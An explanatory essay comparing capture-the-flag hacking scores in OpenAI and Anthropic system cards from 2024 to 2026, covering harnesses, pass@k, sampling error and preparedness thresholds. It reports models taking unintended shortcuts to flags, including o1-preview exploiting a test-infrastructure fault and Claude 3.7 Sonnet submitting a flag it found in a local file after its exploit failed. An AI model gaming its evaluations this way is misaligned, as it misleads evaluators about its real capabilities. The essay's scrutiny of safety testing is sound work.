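# Capture-the-flag hacking scores in AI developers' system cards, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5

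## What a capture-the-flag score measures and how it is calculated

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle. Its author builds a website, a program or an encryption scheme with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Anyone who submits the right string has solved the exercise. Security professionals and students have long competed at CTFs, and teachers use them to train and grade. More recently the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to set these exercises to their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run new models on a collection of them and print the share solved in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. (Anthropic and Google have also called theirs a model card.)

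In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that a near-final version of o1-preview scored 2.5% on the hardest exercises in the company's collection. Seven months later, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 scored 59% on exercises with the same difficulty label. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to the models, because a capture-the-flag score also depends on the choice of exercises, the software around the model, the number of attempts and, with collections this small, luck.

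### Categories and tiers

OpenAI sorts its exercises into five categories. In web exercises, the flag sits on a machine that runs flawed web software, and the solver has to break in over the network. In reverse engineering, the solver takes apart a finished program. In binary exploitation, which players call pwn, the solver looks for inputs that make a running program do something its author never intended. In cryptography exercises, a flawed cipher protects the flag. The miscellaneous category holds everything else, from problem-solving tasks to unusual security techniques. Some other collections add forensics, the recovery of information from stored files and records.

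OpenAI's collection of somewhat over a hundred exercises has three difficulty tiers: high school, collegiate and professional. An in-house security expert decides how much knowledge each exercise requires. For the collegiate and professional tiers, OpenAI selects only exercises that require chaining at least two exploitation steps and can't be solved just by copying a textbook example. In 2024 OpenAI exempted the high school tier from this rule because it did not use that tier to judge risk. By April 2025 most of the high school exercises had to meet the rule too.

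A model can solve exercises in a harder tier without solving any in an easier one. In September 2024, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini each solved a few professional exercises but no collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen. A model gets credit for reaching the flag by any route, but the tier reflects the difficulty of the route the exercise's author intended.

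CTFs also vary in difficulty. Anthropic reports that it entered its Claude models in human hacking contests during 2025, including two CTFs held within a month of each other. In PicoCTF, a contest for high school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges (78%) and finished in the top 3% of teams. In PlaidCTF, which attracts experts, it solved none, as did about 70% of the teams that entered. A reader who saw only the two percentages would have guessed that they came from very different systems.

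### Why developers use them

Capture-the-flag exercises are appealing partly for practical reasons. A program can check a flag, so no one has to grade answers by hand. The targets are built to be attacked, so the test does no harm. People have usually tried the same exercises, which gives some idea of how hard they are.

CTF scores can be read as a sign of hacking ability because players, like real attackers, must find a weakness in unfamiliar code and then get an exploit to work. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) calls carefully chosen CTFs effective proxies for real-world hacking, but concedes that a typical exercise covers one skill in a self-contained setting, while a real operation may link several discovered weaknesses. CTF players also know in advance that a weakness exists, and in most CTFs nobody is watching the target or trying to throw them out. So failure on easy exercises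 is decent evidence that a model cannot do much damage by itself, provided the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. Success on hard exercises is weaker evidence that it can. In April 2025 OpenAI added cyber ranges, emulated networks in which a model must carry out an operation of several linked stages, partly to cover what single exercises leave out.

### Cybench

OpenAI keeps its own collection of exercises. The closest thing to a shared benchmark is Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level exercises that Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released in August 2024. They took the exercises from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. They wrote a solution script for each exercise to confirm that it was solvable.

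Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time is a better measure than the points organizers assign before a contest, because it is based on how players performed. It is still rough, because it reflects the fastest team rather than a typical one and depends on which teams competed. Zhang and colleagues hesitate to compare times across competitions. But in their first round of tests, first-solve time tracked difficulty for AI models well. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried every task once. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Of the tasks that had taken 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model.

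Cybench can yield several scores for the same model. In the unguided mode, the model gets only the task and is scored on whether it finds the flag. In the subtask mode, it answers a series of questions leading to the flag, and evaluators can count either the final flag or the share of questions answered correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 10.0% unguided and 46.8% on the questions. A "Cybench score" with no mode specified should mean the unguided score, but it is worth checking.

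The solutions to public exercises are public too, so the risk of contamination, where a model scores higher because it has seen an exercise or its solution, grows with time. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks, nearly half of them newer than December 2023, when the training data of all but one of their eight models ended. Models trained later do not have that protection. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence of contamination on another benchmark, which takes its tasks from a contest run by New York University students. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but earned no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop to zero by itself. A model allowed to browse the web during the test could also find the solutions there.

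### The harness

A language model produces text, so it needs software called a harness to attempt a CTF. The harness passes the model's commands to a test machine, returns the output, and stops the attempt at a limit on turns, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI gave o1-preview a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The original Cybench harness allowed only 15 rounds, kept just the last three exchanges in the model's memory, and capped each response at 2,000 tokens.

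That last cap was too low for o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. At 2,000 tokens the model often returned an empty response, so its score would have reflected the cap rather than its hacking ability. Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768 tokens.

They also varied the harness for two models, giving each three attempts per task and keeping the best. When they replaced the plain command line with a more flexible simulated terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17.5% to 20.0% and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10.0%. On 40 tasks, those are differences of one task and three tasks, which could be due to chance. Still, the two scores moved in opposite directions, which is a reason to doubt that any one harness is neutral between models from different companies. Anthropic saw a clearer effect at PicoCTF, where Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the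 challenges into a chat window by hand and did far better with direct access to Kali Linux.

The score also depends on willingness, since a model that declines to hack gets the same zero as one that cannot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which scores four models on Cybench, describes "soft refusals" by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in which the model gave general advice on how to approach an exercise without taking the steps. Developers often try to avoid refusals by testing a version of the model without the usual safety training.

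Using prompts, tools, extra training and budget to draw out a model's ability is called elicitation. Errors in elicitation mostly make scores too low, because a harness can fail to reveal ability but cannot create it, which is why OpenAI describes its results as likely lower bounds. A developer can improve both the harness and the model in the same year, so comparing one generation's percentage with the next doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

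### Counting attempts

A model that fails an exercise once may solve it on the next try, because a language model's output is partly random. Developers therefore run each exercise several times and call each complete attempt a rollout. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of exercises that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

The choice of k makes a large difference to the score. If each attempt at an exercise succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

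| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 12 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 46% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 93% | 99.9% |

A model that solves an exercise one time in twenty will almost certainly fail it at pass@1 and will probably solve it at pass@30. Which measure is more useful depends on the attacker being considered. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) points out that pass@k amounts to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k answers. That is unrealistic for a programmer who wants one working suggestion, but less so for a hacker, who can usually tell when a break-in has worked and can easily automate further attempts. However, a real defender might notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

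The same percentage can thus stand for quite different abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on Cybench in 2024 by solving 7 of 40 tasks with one attempt at each. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also solved 7 of 40, but with ten attempts at each.

The formula cannot convert a whole benchmark's score from one k to another, because exercises differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 5% on each of two collections. If it has a 5% chance on every exercise in the first, its pass@12 there is 46%. If it always solves one exercise in twenty in the second and never solves the rest, its pass@12 there is still 5%. Real collections lie somewhere between, so applying the formula to an average gives at best an upper limit. Codex, a model built by Chen and colleagues, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. If all the problems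 had been equally hard, twelve samples would have raised that to 98%, but even a hundred raised it only to 70.2%.

The reliable way to get pass@k is to measure it, and here the standard method comes from the same paper. Run n rollouts of an exercise, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Then work out how often a random selection of k of those rollouts would contain at least one success:

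pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average of the formula's result over all exercises. With 16 rollouts, one success and k = 12, a random selection of twelve leaves out the successful rollout a quarter of the time, so the exercise counts as 0.75. With two successes, it counts as 0.95. Chen and colleagues warn against estimating the success rate p from the rollouts and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the result is too low on average. In the example with one success, p would be 1/16 and the result 0.54 instead of 0.75.

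For o3, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts of each exercise and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". The phrase could loosely describe the standard estimator, which counts one success in 16 as 0.75. It could also mean that OpenAI picked the most favorable 12 rollouts for each exercise, in which case a single success counts as 1 and the figure is really a pass@16. For an exercise that the model has a 5% chance of solving per attempt, the two readings give 46% and 56% on average. They hardly differ for exercises that the model almost always or almost never solves. The ambiguity could therefore change a whole tier's score by several points or by almost nothing, depending on how many exercises the model solves only occasionally.

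### Sampling error

Even with the harness and the number of attempts fixed, a score on a few dozen exercises is imprecise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's exercises as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If each exercise is either solved or unsolved, the standard error of a score s on n exercises is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s.

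For a score of 50% on 50 exercises, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the interval runs from about 36% to 64%, or plus or minus 14 points. The same score on Cybench's 40 tasks would have an interval of plus or minus 15 points. The formula gives a narrower interval for scores near 0% or 100%, but it is less reliable there with so few exercises. Fractional scores like the 0.75 above make the interval slightly too wide.

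More attempts per exercise average out the model's own randomness, but not the luck of which exercises the testers chose. In an example from Miller where difficulties are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance. A collection of exercises may also contain less information than its size suggests, because exercises from the same contest could be related. When questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger than one calculated as if they were independent. Miller found it three times as large on one reading test.

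OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals for pass@1 by resampling the model's attempts at each exercise. It notes that this method leaves out most of the variation between exercises and can make the intervals too tight. The intervals are a reasonable estimate of how much the score would vary if the same model tried the same exercises again, but they are much too narrow for judging how good the model is at CTFs in general.

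The difference between two models' scores is subject to the errors in both. If each model scores about 50% on 50 exercises, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. When both models attempted the same exercises, comparing their results exercise by exercise can reduce this margin by accounting for differences in difficulty. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 14 points. OpenAI's cards for o1-preview and o3 give only a success rate per tier, not the list of exercises each model solved that this comparison requires, so an outside reader has to use the wider margin. A rise from 2.5% to 59% is well beyond that margin, but a ten-point rise between neighboring models usually would not be.

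### What the scores feed into

Developers run these tests mainly to decide what precautions a model needs, and each of the three has a written policy for that decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated hacking risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model was Medium if, for example, it more than doubled the speed of a human attacker at key tasks. With safeguards in place, a model had to be at Medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and at High or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced this scheme in April 2025, kept only High and Critical, because OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in its actual work. For hacking, High means roughly that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs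 them during development.

OpenAI classes CTFs as "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability itself. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance. A model that stays below the thresholds may need no further study. If a model crosses them, an internal Safety Advisory Group can order deeper tests or recommend that OpenAI treat the model as High. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no CTF score decides the classification automatically. OpenAI compared o3's pass@12 with such a threshold but did not publish the threshold's value in the card.

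In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, still using the Preparedness Framework, named the company's Astra model as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024 and has revised since. It defines critical capability levels for cybersecurity and other areas. At these levels, a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google's tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one.

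Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in early versions, Anthropic defined levels of capability, tied each to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, and promised to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. According to the summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, the abilities that would require the third level in the October 2024 version concerned weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research. Anthropic listed cyber operations in that version as an ability to keep investigating, without a formal threshold. Its CTF scores from that period therefore informed a judgment, whereas OpenAI's counted toward a defined threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's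 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review, and covers the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

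## OpenAI from GPT-4o to o1, August to December 2024

Between August and December 2024, OpenAI published capture-the-flag results for four models in three system cards and rated the cybersecurity risk of all four as Low. The test changed during this period, and by the end of the year o1-preview had three different scores on the professional tier.

| Card | Model | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
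|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | GPT-4o | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| September | o1-preview, near-final | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September | o1-preview, final | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| September | o1-mini | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| December | o1-preview | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| December | o1, near-final | 12 | 46.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a test of the company's flagship model at the time on 172 exercises in web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It often started with a sensible approach and could correct mistakes in its own code. But it tended to stick with an approach that wasn't working, and it sometimes printed a file so large that it filled the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

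A better harness can prevent that last kind of failure. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of such improvements on 85 exercises from InterCode-CTF, a public benchmark built from PicoCTF's practice material for high school students. With a basic harness that allowed ten commands, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 within ten attempts. The researchers then installed more tools, cut off overlong output, let the model see its full history and gave it 30 turns. They also had it write out its reasoning before each command and pause once to plan. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 exercises within five attempts, and 81 when o1-preview wrote the plan.

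Turtayev and colleagues think their result contradicts OpenAI's finding on GPT-4o. I̶t only partly does, because their exercises were probably easier.

Even with the basic harness, GPT-4o solved half of the InterCode exercises, compared with 19% of OpenAI's high school tier, where it had three times as many rounds. There were also signs that GPT models had seen some of the InterCode exercises in training. But that would have raised scores with both the basic and the improved harness, so the rise from 43 to 79 is still good evidence that a weak harness can make a model score well below its ability. OpenAI keeps its own exercises private, so outsiders can't check how much a better harness would have raised GPT-4o's score on them.

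### o1-preview and o1-mini

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller, cheaper o1-mini. It had trained both to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to success. OpenAI now described its capture-the-flag collection as over a hundred exercises, and it had added the miscellaneous category, doubled the rounds of tool use to 60 and raised the number of attempts to 12.

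These changes seem to have made little difference to GPT-4o. In its announcement of o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) gave GPT-4o's high school score with 12 attempts as 20.0%, one point more than in August. In the same comparison, o1-preview scored 43.0% and o1-mini scored 28.7%. The comparison covers only the easiest tier, and OpenAI did not say how many rounds GPT-4o had this time, but it is the best evidence from these months that o1-preview was better at hacking than GPT-4o. If the tier had 40 exercises, the 23-point gap would be slightly larger than the margin of error.

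OpenAI's system card gives two sets of scores for o1-preview. The first, lower set came from a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before it was finished. That checkpoint did slightly worse than o1-mini in both tiers where either model solved anything. The final checkpoint did clearly better than o1-mini, but its scores appear only in a parenthesis later in the paragraph.

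OpenAI also distinguishes between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models. A pre-mitigation model is a research version without the additional safety training that OpenAI applies before launch. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI used this version to estimate the worst case and decide how tightly to secure the model, and used the post-mitigation version to decide whether it could release the model. The o1-preview and o1-mini scores in the table are all post-mitigation.

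The near-final o1-preview's low scores probably had more to do with that particular checkpoint than with any general tendency of safety training to make models refuse to hack. The final version also had safety training, and OpenAI reports that it roughly matched the pre-mitigation model.

### Why the professional scores were higher than the collegiate ones

GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini each solved some professional exercises but no collegiate ones. The collegiate tier was much smaller, so a score of zero there could easily be bad luck. If there were 24 collegiate exercises and the final o1-preview had a 7.3% chance of solving each one within its 12 attempts, it would still fail all of them about one time in six.

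Most of the o1 models' solutions used unforeseen shortcuts. OpenAI gives the example of an exercise meant to require an advanced programming technique, which the model solved with a simple one. Public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so the model probably had not memorized the answer.

In one attempt, a pre-mitigation version of o1-preview obtained a flag through a fault in the test infrastructure. A risk assessment can reasonably count shortcuts like this, since a real attacker would use them too.

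The odd ordering was gone by December, when OpenAI listed o1-preview at 25% on the collegiate tier and 16% on the professional tier, and o1 at 13% on both.

### Three professional scores for o1-preview

OpenAI never published the size of the professional tier. If it had 80 exercises, o1-preview's scores of 2.5%, 7.3% and 16% would mean about 2, 6 and 13 solved exercises.

The rise from 2.5% to 7.3% came from a change of checkpoint. OpenAI reported both figures in the same card, under the same stated conditions, so the final model seems to have been better at these exercises than the near-final one, though with such small numbers luck may have contributed. The rise in the high school score from 26.7% to 43.0% also suggests that the final model was better.

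The rise from 7.3% to 16% is harder to explain. OpenAI attributed the differences from the September card to an "updated evaluation methodology" and called them slight, although the professional score more than doubled and the collegiate score went from 0% to 25%. The conditions OpenAI described had not changed: 12 attempts, up to 60 rounds, Kali Linux and the same rules for selecting exercises. The change must therefore have been in something it left out, such as the prompts, how the harness handled the model's commands, or the exercises. OpenAI also did not specify which o1-preview checkpoint the December figures came from.

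In its January 2025 *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI reported that it had fixed startup problems and other bugs in a few exercises over time, less than 10% of the collection. These repairs could partly explain why o1-preview's score on the professional tier rose from 7.3% to 16%, since a broken exercise may be impossible to solve. They are unlikely to explain all of it. Even if OpenAI had repaired a tenth of the tier, o1-preview would have needed to solve nearly all of the repaired exercises to make that gain, and it had previously solved only about one in fourteen across the tier.

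How much o1's 13% looks like progress depends on which o1-preview figure it is compared with. It is five times the first September figure, a little under twice the second, and slightly below the December figure, the only one OpenAI presents as comparable. The same problem affects any attempt to measure progress from GPT-4o's 1% in August to o1's 13% in December.

### Why o1 scored below its own preview

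o1 was supposed to be the finished model that o1-preview had previewed, yet it scored lower in every tier. The gaps of 4 points on the high school tier and 3 on the professional tier could easily be chance. So could the 12-point collegiate gap, which would be three exercises in a tier of 24. But OpenAI did not appeal to chance. It put the gap down largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

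This is plausible, because a harness can run a command only if the model writes it in the expected format. Turtayev and colleagues found that their best agent fell from 81 solved exercises to 73 when they stopped forcing its replies into a fixed structure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on other kinds of tasks and estimated that around 70% of its failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. The version of o1 that the American and British government institutes tested also had trouble with tool calls and output formatting, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

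The explanation led to a dispute about which o1 OpenAI had tested. The analyst Dylan Patel said that o1 looked worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run the preparedness tests, which include the CTFs, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. The blogger thezvi quoted the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected that OpenAI was supposed to check the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but had checked a substantially weaker one.

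Roon's defense was that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do. This is a weak defense, because a test meant to rule out danger should use the strongest version available, even if a showcase doesn't have to.

thezvi was right about the CTF scores but too sweeping about the card as a whole. OpenAI had disclosed that the o1 in its preparedness tests was a near-final model, though it labeled the results simply as o1's. On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card with more detail. It had run the preparedness tests and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, on the near-final checkpoint. It had run other safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, on the model released on 5 December. The released model shared the same base model but was better at following instructions and formats, and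 OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied to it.

That judgment is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. OpenAI had blamed o1's low CTF scores on poor instruction-following, then improved its instruction-following before release. In September, the last changes to o1-preview had nearly tripled its professional score. The released o1 may well have scored above 13%, and perhaps above o1-preview's 16%, but OpenAI gave no CTF scores for it in the card. It also gave none for the improved o1 it launched on 17 December.

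### The Low rating and the lower bound

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a Low-risk model gives attackers meaningful help only with non-programming work, such as translation, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself. A model that writes its own code to solve about one in eight professional exercises does not clearly fit that definition. But in all three cards, OpenAI concluded only that the models did not advance real-world exploitation enough to reach Medium. A model could reach Medium by speeding up human attackers, which a CTF score does not measure. OpenAI did not publish a CTF score that would have counted as Medium, so outsiders could not tell how close the models had come.

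In the December card OpenAI also cautioned that its preparedness results were only a lower bound on risk. thezvi agreed, but pointed out that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. A low score is reassuring only if testers can roughly estimate how much higher a determined attacker could push it, and OpenAI gave no such estimate.

thezvi suspected that o1 might really belong at Medium in cybersecurity, but would have been surprised by High. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a Medium model, so an error of that size would not have blocked o1. thezvi's larger concern was that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future High model as Medium and release it.

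## Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, June 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI's 2024 system cards gave a percentage for each difficulty tier. Anthropic also ran capture-the-flag exercises on its Claude models that year but published little more than its conclusion that each model was safe enough to release. It first gave scores for a whole set of exercises in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

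### Claude 3 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's earlier *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, describes tests of a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in that family, that refused less often than the public one. The tasks fell into six classes. Some required the model to find and explain an advanced vulnerability in a codebase, and others required it to write a working exploit. Opus would reach Anthropic's warning level if it succeeded at least 20% of the time in at least two classes and security researchers judged that its transcripts showed an expert's intuition about vulnerabilities.

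Opus scored 30% on one of the tasks that asked it to find a weakness. That was above the 20% threshold, but the model had needed substantial hints, and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Anthropic's advisers decided that Opus had not passed. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tasks and tended to try generic exploits. With detailed hints, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic thought better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of these failures.

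Anthropic published no capture-the-flag score for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. According to the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the increase over Opus was too small to require the full set of tests under the company's policy, but Anthropic ran some anyway, including capture-the-flag exercises in finding weaknesses and developing exploits. Anthropic reported that the model stayed below numerical "thresholds of concern" set beforehand. It did not publish the thresholds, the number of exercises or attempts, or the tools used. Because the tested model had safety training, Anthropic had to work around refusals, and it warned that a version trained only to be helpful might do better.

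Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same name in October 2024, and later referred to it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* lists five categories of exercise for it: pwn, reverse engineering, cryptography, web, and network security. It reports only that the model had improved at "certain types" of exercise, without specifying which types or by how much. Anthropic had also used stronger elicitation than before, so the result does not separate improvement in the model from improvement in the testing. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the third level of safeguards. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested the model and published their results in a separate report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

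These documents support a qualitative ranking, with each model somewhat better than the last, but they don't allow a comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview or o1.

### What Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 33 capture-the-flag exercises and three cyber ranges. Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, helped design and run the tests. Its experts wrote the pwn exercises for these tests, so the model could not have seen them in training. The cryptography and network exercises were also custom-made, while the reverse engineering exercises came from recent competitions.

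The model worked on a Kali Linux machine with a command line, Python, a code editor and standard security tools. Anthropic also built a new terminal tool that let the model manage several sessions at once. Anthropic tested both the production model and a helpful-only version to make sure refusals were not lowering the scores. It set no limit on turns, time or tokens.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Attempts |
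|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 30 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 30 |
| Pwn | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 | 30 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 30 |
| Network | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 30 |
| Cyber ranges, with special harness | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 5 |
| **Total, Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | **13 of 23** | **4 of 13** | |
| **Total, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)** | **11 of 23** | **2 of 13** | |

With 30 attempts allowed per exercise, failures are more informative than successes. If a model fails an exercise 30 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is very probably below 10%, whereas a single success in 30 attempts is enough to count as a solve and is consistent with a chance anywhere from about 3% to 100%. This suits a test meant to rule out danger, but the 56% on easy exercises is weak evidence of how often Claude would succeed on its first try.

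Results varied widely by category. The model did well on web exercises, and Anthropic attributed its failures there to general reasoning rather than a lack of web security knowledge. In cryptography, it tended to resort to weak brute-force guessing, though it was good at refining a script over many steps. It struggled with pwn exercises when error messages gave little detail, and in reverse engineering it could manage only the most basic operations. However, some categories have only one, three or four exercises, which is a very small sample, and pwn makes up almost half of the easy exercises. The same model would have had a higher total on a suite with more web exercises and fewer pwn exercises.

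Claude found at least one flag by a shortcut. When it had trouble reaching the service it was supposed to attack, it searched the machine it was on and found the flag in a file. It kept trying to make its exploit work, and submitted the flag from the file after that failed. Anthropic called this a way to "cheat" and said it reviewed some transcripts for false successes, but did not say whether this flag counted toward the five pwn exercises solved. OpenAI had seen o1-preview take a similar shortcut.

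### The hard exercises Anthropic did not run

Anthropic had harder exercises but did not use them. Its rule was to run them if a model solved medium exercises within 30 attempts in network, pwn and at least one other category, or if experts judged that the model significantly helped unsophisticated attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved medium exercises in web and cryptography, but none in network or pwn.

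Requiring breadth makes sense, since an attacker who is good only at web puzzles is less worrying than one who can also move through a network. However, the network and pwn categories had only two medium exercises each, so the automatic part of the rule depended on four exercises. Anthropic also skipped the hard exercises, so it did not find out whether Claude could solve any of them. Claude's score on them would probably have been low, but it cannot be assumed to be zero, because o1-preview's results on OpenAI's tiers had shown that failure at one level does not guarantee failure at the next.

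### Networks with and without help

Anthropic treats network exercises and cyber ranges as its main indicators of catastrophic risk because they come closest to a real operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four network exercises, and Anthropic found that it could not chain the steps together by itself. However, it completed two of the three cyber ranges, which had 25 to 50 machines each.

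This is mostly due to the tools. On the ranges, Claude used Incalmo, a harness that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had helped to develop. Incalmo handles the low-level work, so the model can give simpler instructions and concentrate on planning. Claude had five trials on each range and succeeded if it extracted all of the target data in at least one of them. It often stopped after getting only part of the data. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published the month after the release, states that the company's models could not succeed on the ranges autonomously without such tools.

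Anthropic did not regard the range results as a sign of immediate harm, because Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios. That is reasonable for a novice using the ordinary product, but a skilled attacker could build a similar harness for another setting, and the unassisted score of zero would then understate the risk. The totals of 13 easy and 4 medium exercises solved include the two ranges. Without them, Claude solved 15 of 33 capture-the-flag exercises, 12 easy and 3 medium.

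### Easy, medium and professional

Anthropic's difficulty labels come from SOLVE, a scoring system that Irregular created. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains that an evaluator who knows the solution answers questions about how hard it is to analyze the code, find the weakness and develop the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the exercise takes. A formula combines the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which is close to the score of the most difficult part. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve easy exercises (below 4). Medium exercises (4 to 6.9) suit an experienced researcher, and hard ones (7 to 8.9) suit an expert. Anthropic gave rough times for a human to solve each kind: under three hours for easy, three to five for medium and far more than five for hard.

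OpenAI's tiers also depend on expert judgment, but they are based on the knowledge an exercise requires, and the upper two include only exercises that involve chaining at least two exploitation steps. An exercise with one extremely subtle weakness could therefore be hard on the SOLVE scale but not qualify for the professional tier. OpenAI's rule also does not specify how many hours a professional exercise should take.

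None of Anthropic's labels corresponds to OpenAI's "professional" tier. Judging by the descriptions, that tier probably overlaps with Anthropic's medium and hard tiers, but no one outside the companies can check this because neither published its exercises. Claude's 31% on medium exercises (4 of 13) would not be comparable to o1's 13% on the professional tier even if both models had been given the same number of attempts, instead of 30 for Claude and 12 for o1.

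The SOLVE labels also have problems. Irregular tested the system on 16 exercises from DownUnderCTF, an Australian competition, and found that the score accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved an exercise (on a logarithmic scale), which is good for a score that requires no human trials. But the published version does not cover reverse engineering or network simulations, and reverse engineering exercises sometimes got odd scores in the trial. The reverse engineering, network and range exercises make up 11 of the 36 in Anthropic's totals. Their labels must rest on an extension of the system or on judgment, and Anthropic did not explain which. The human times are also imprecise. By the next card, in May 2025, Anthropic had halved the limit for an easy exercise to an hour and a half without changing the range of scores.

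Two more of the live contests that Anthropic entered in 2025 give a better idea of the upper limit of Claude's ability, though Anthropic didn't name the version it used. In March, Claude solved 19 of 20 exercises in a HackTheBox contest between AI agents and human enthusiasts. In April, it solved none in the qualifier for DEF CON's capture-the-flag final, one of the hardest competitions in the field. Both contests used new exercises, so memorized solutions can't explain the HackTheBox result.

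### Cybench

Anthropic first reported Cybench results in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Cybench is the part of the suite closest to OpenAI's professional tier because it includes professional-level tasks. The match is loose, because a task that the fastest human team solved in two minutes may well be too simple for that tier.

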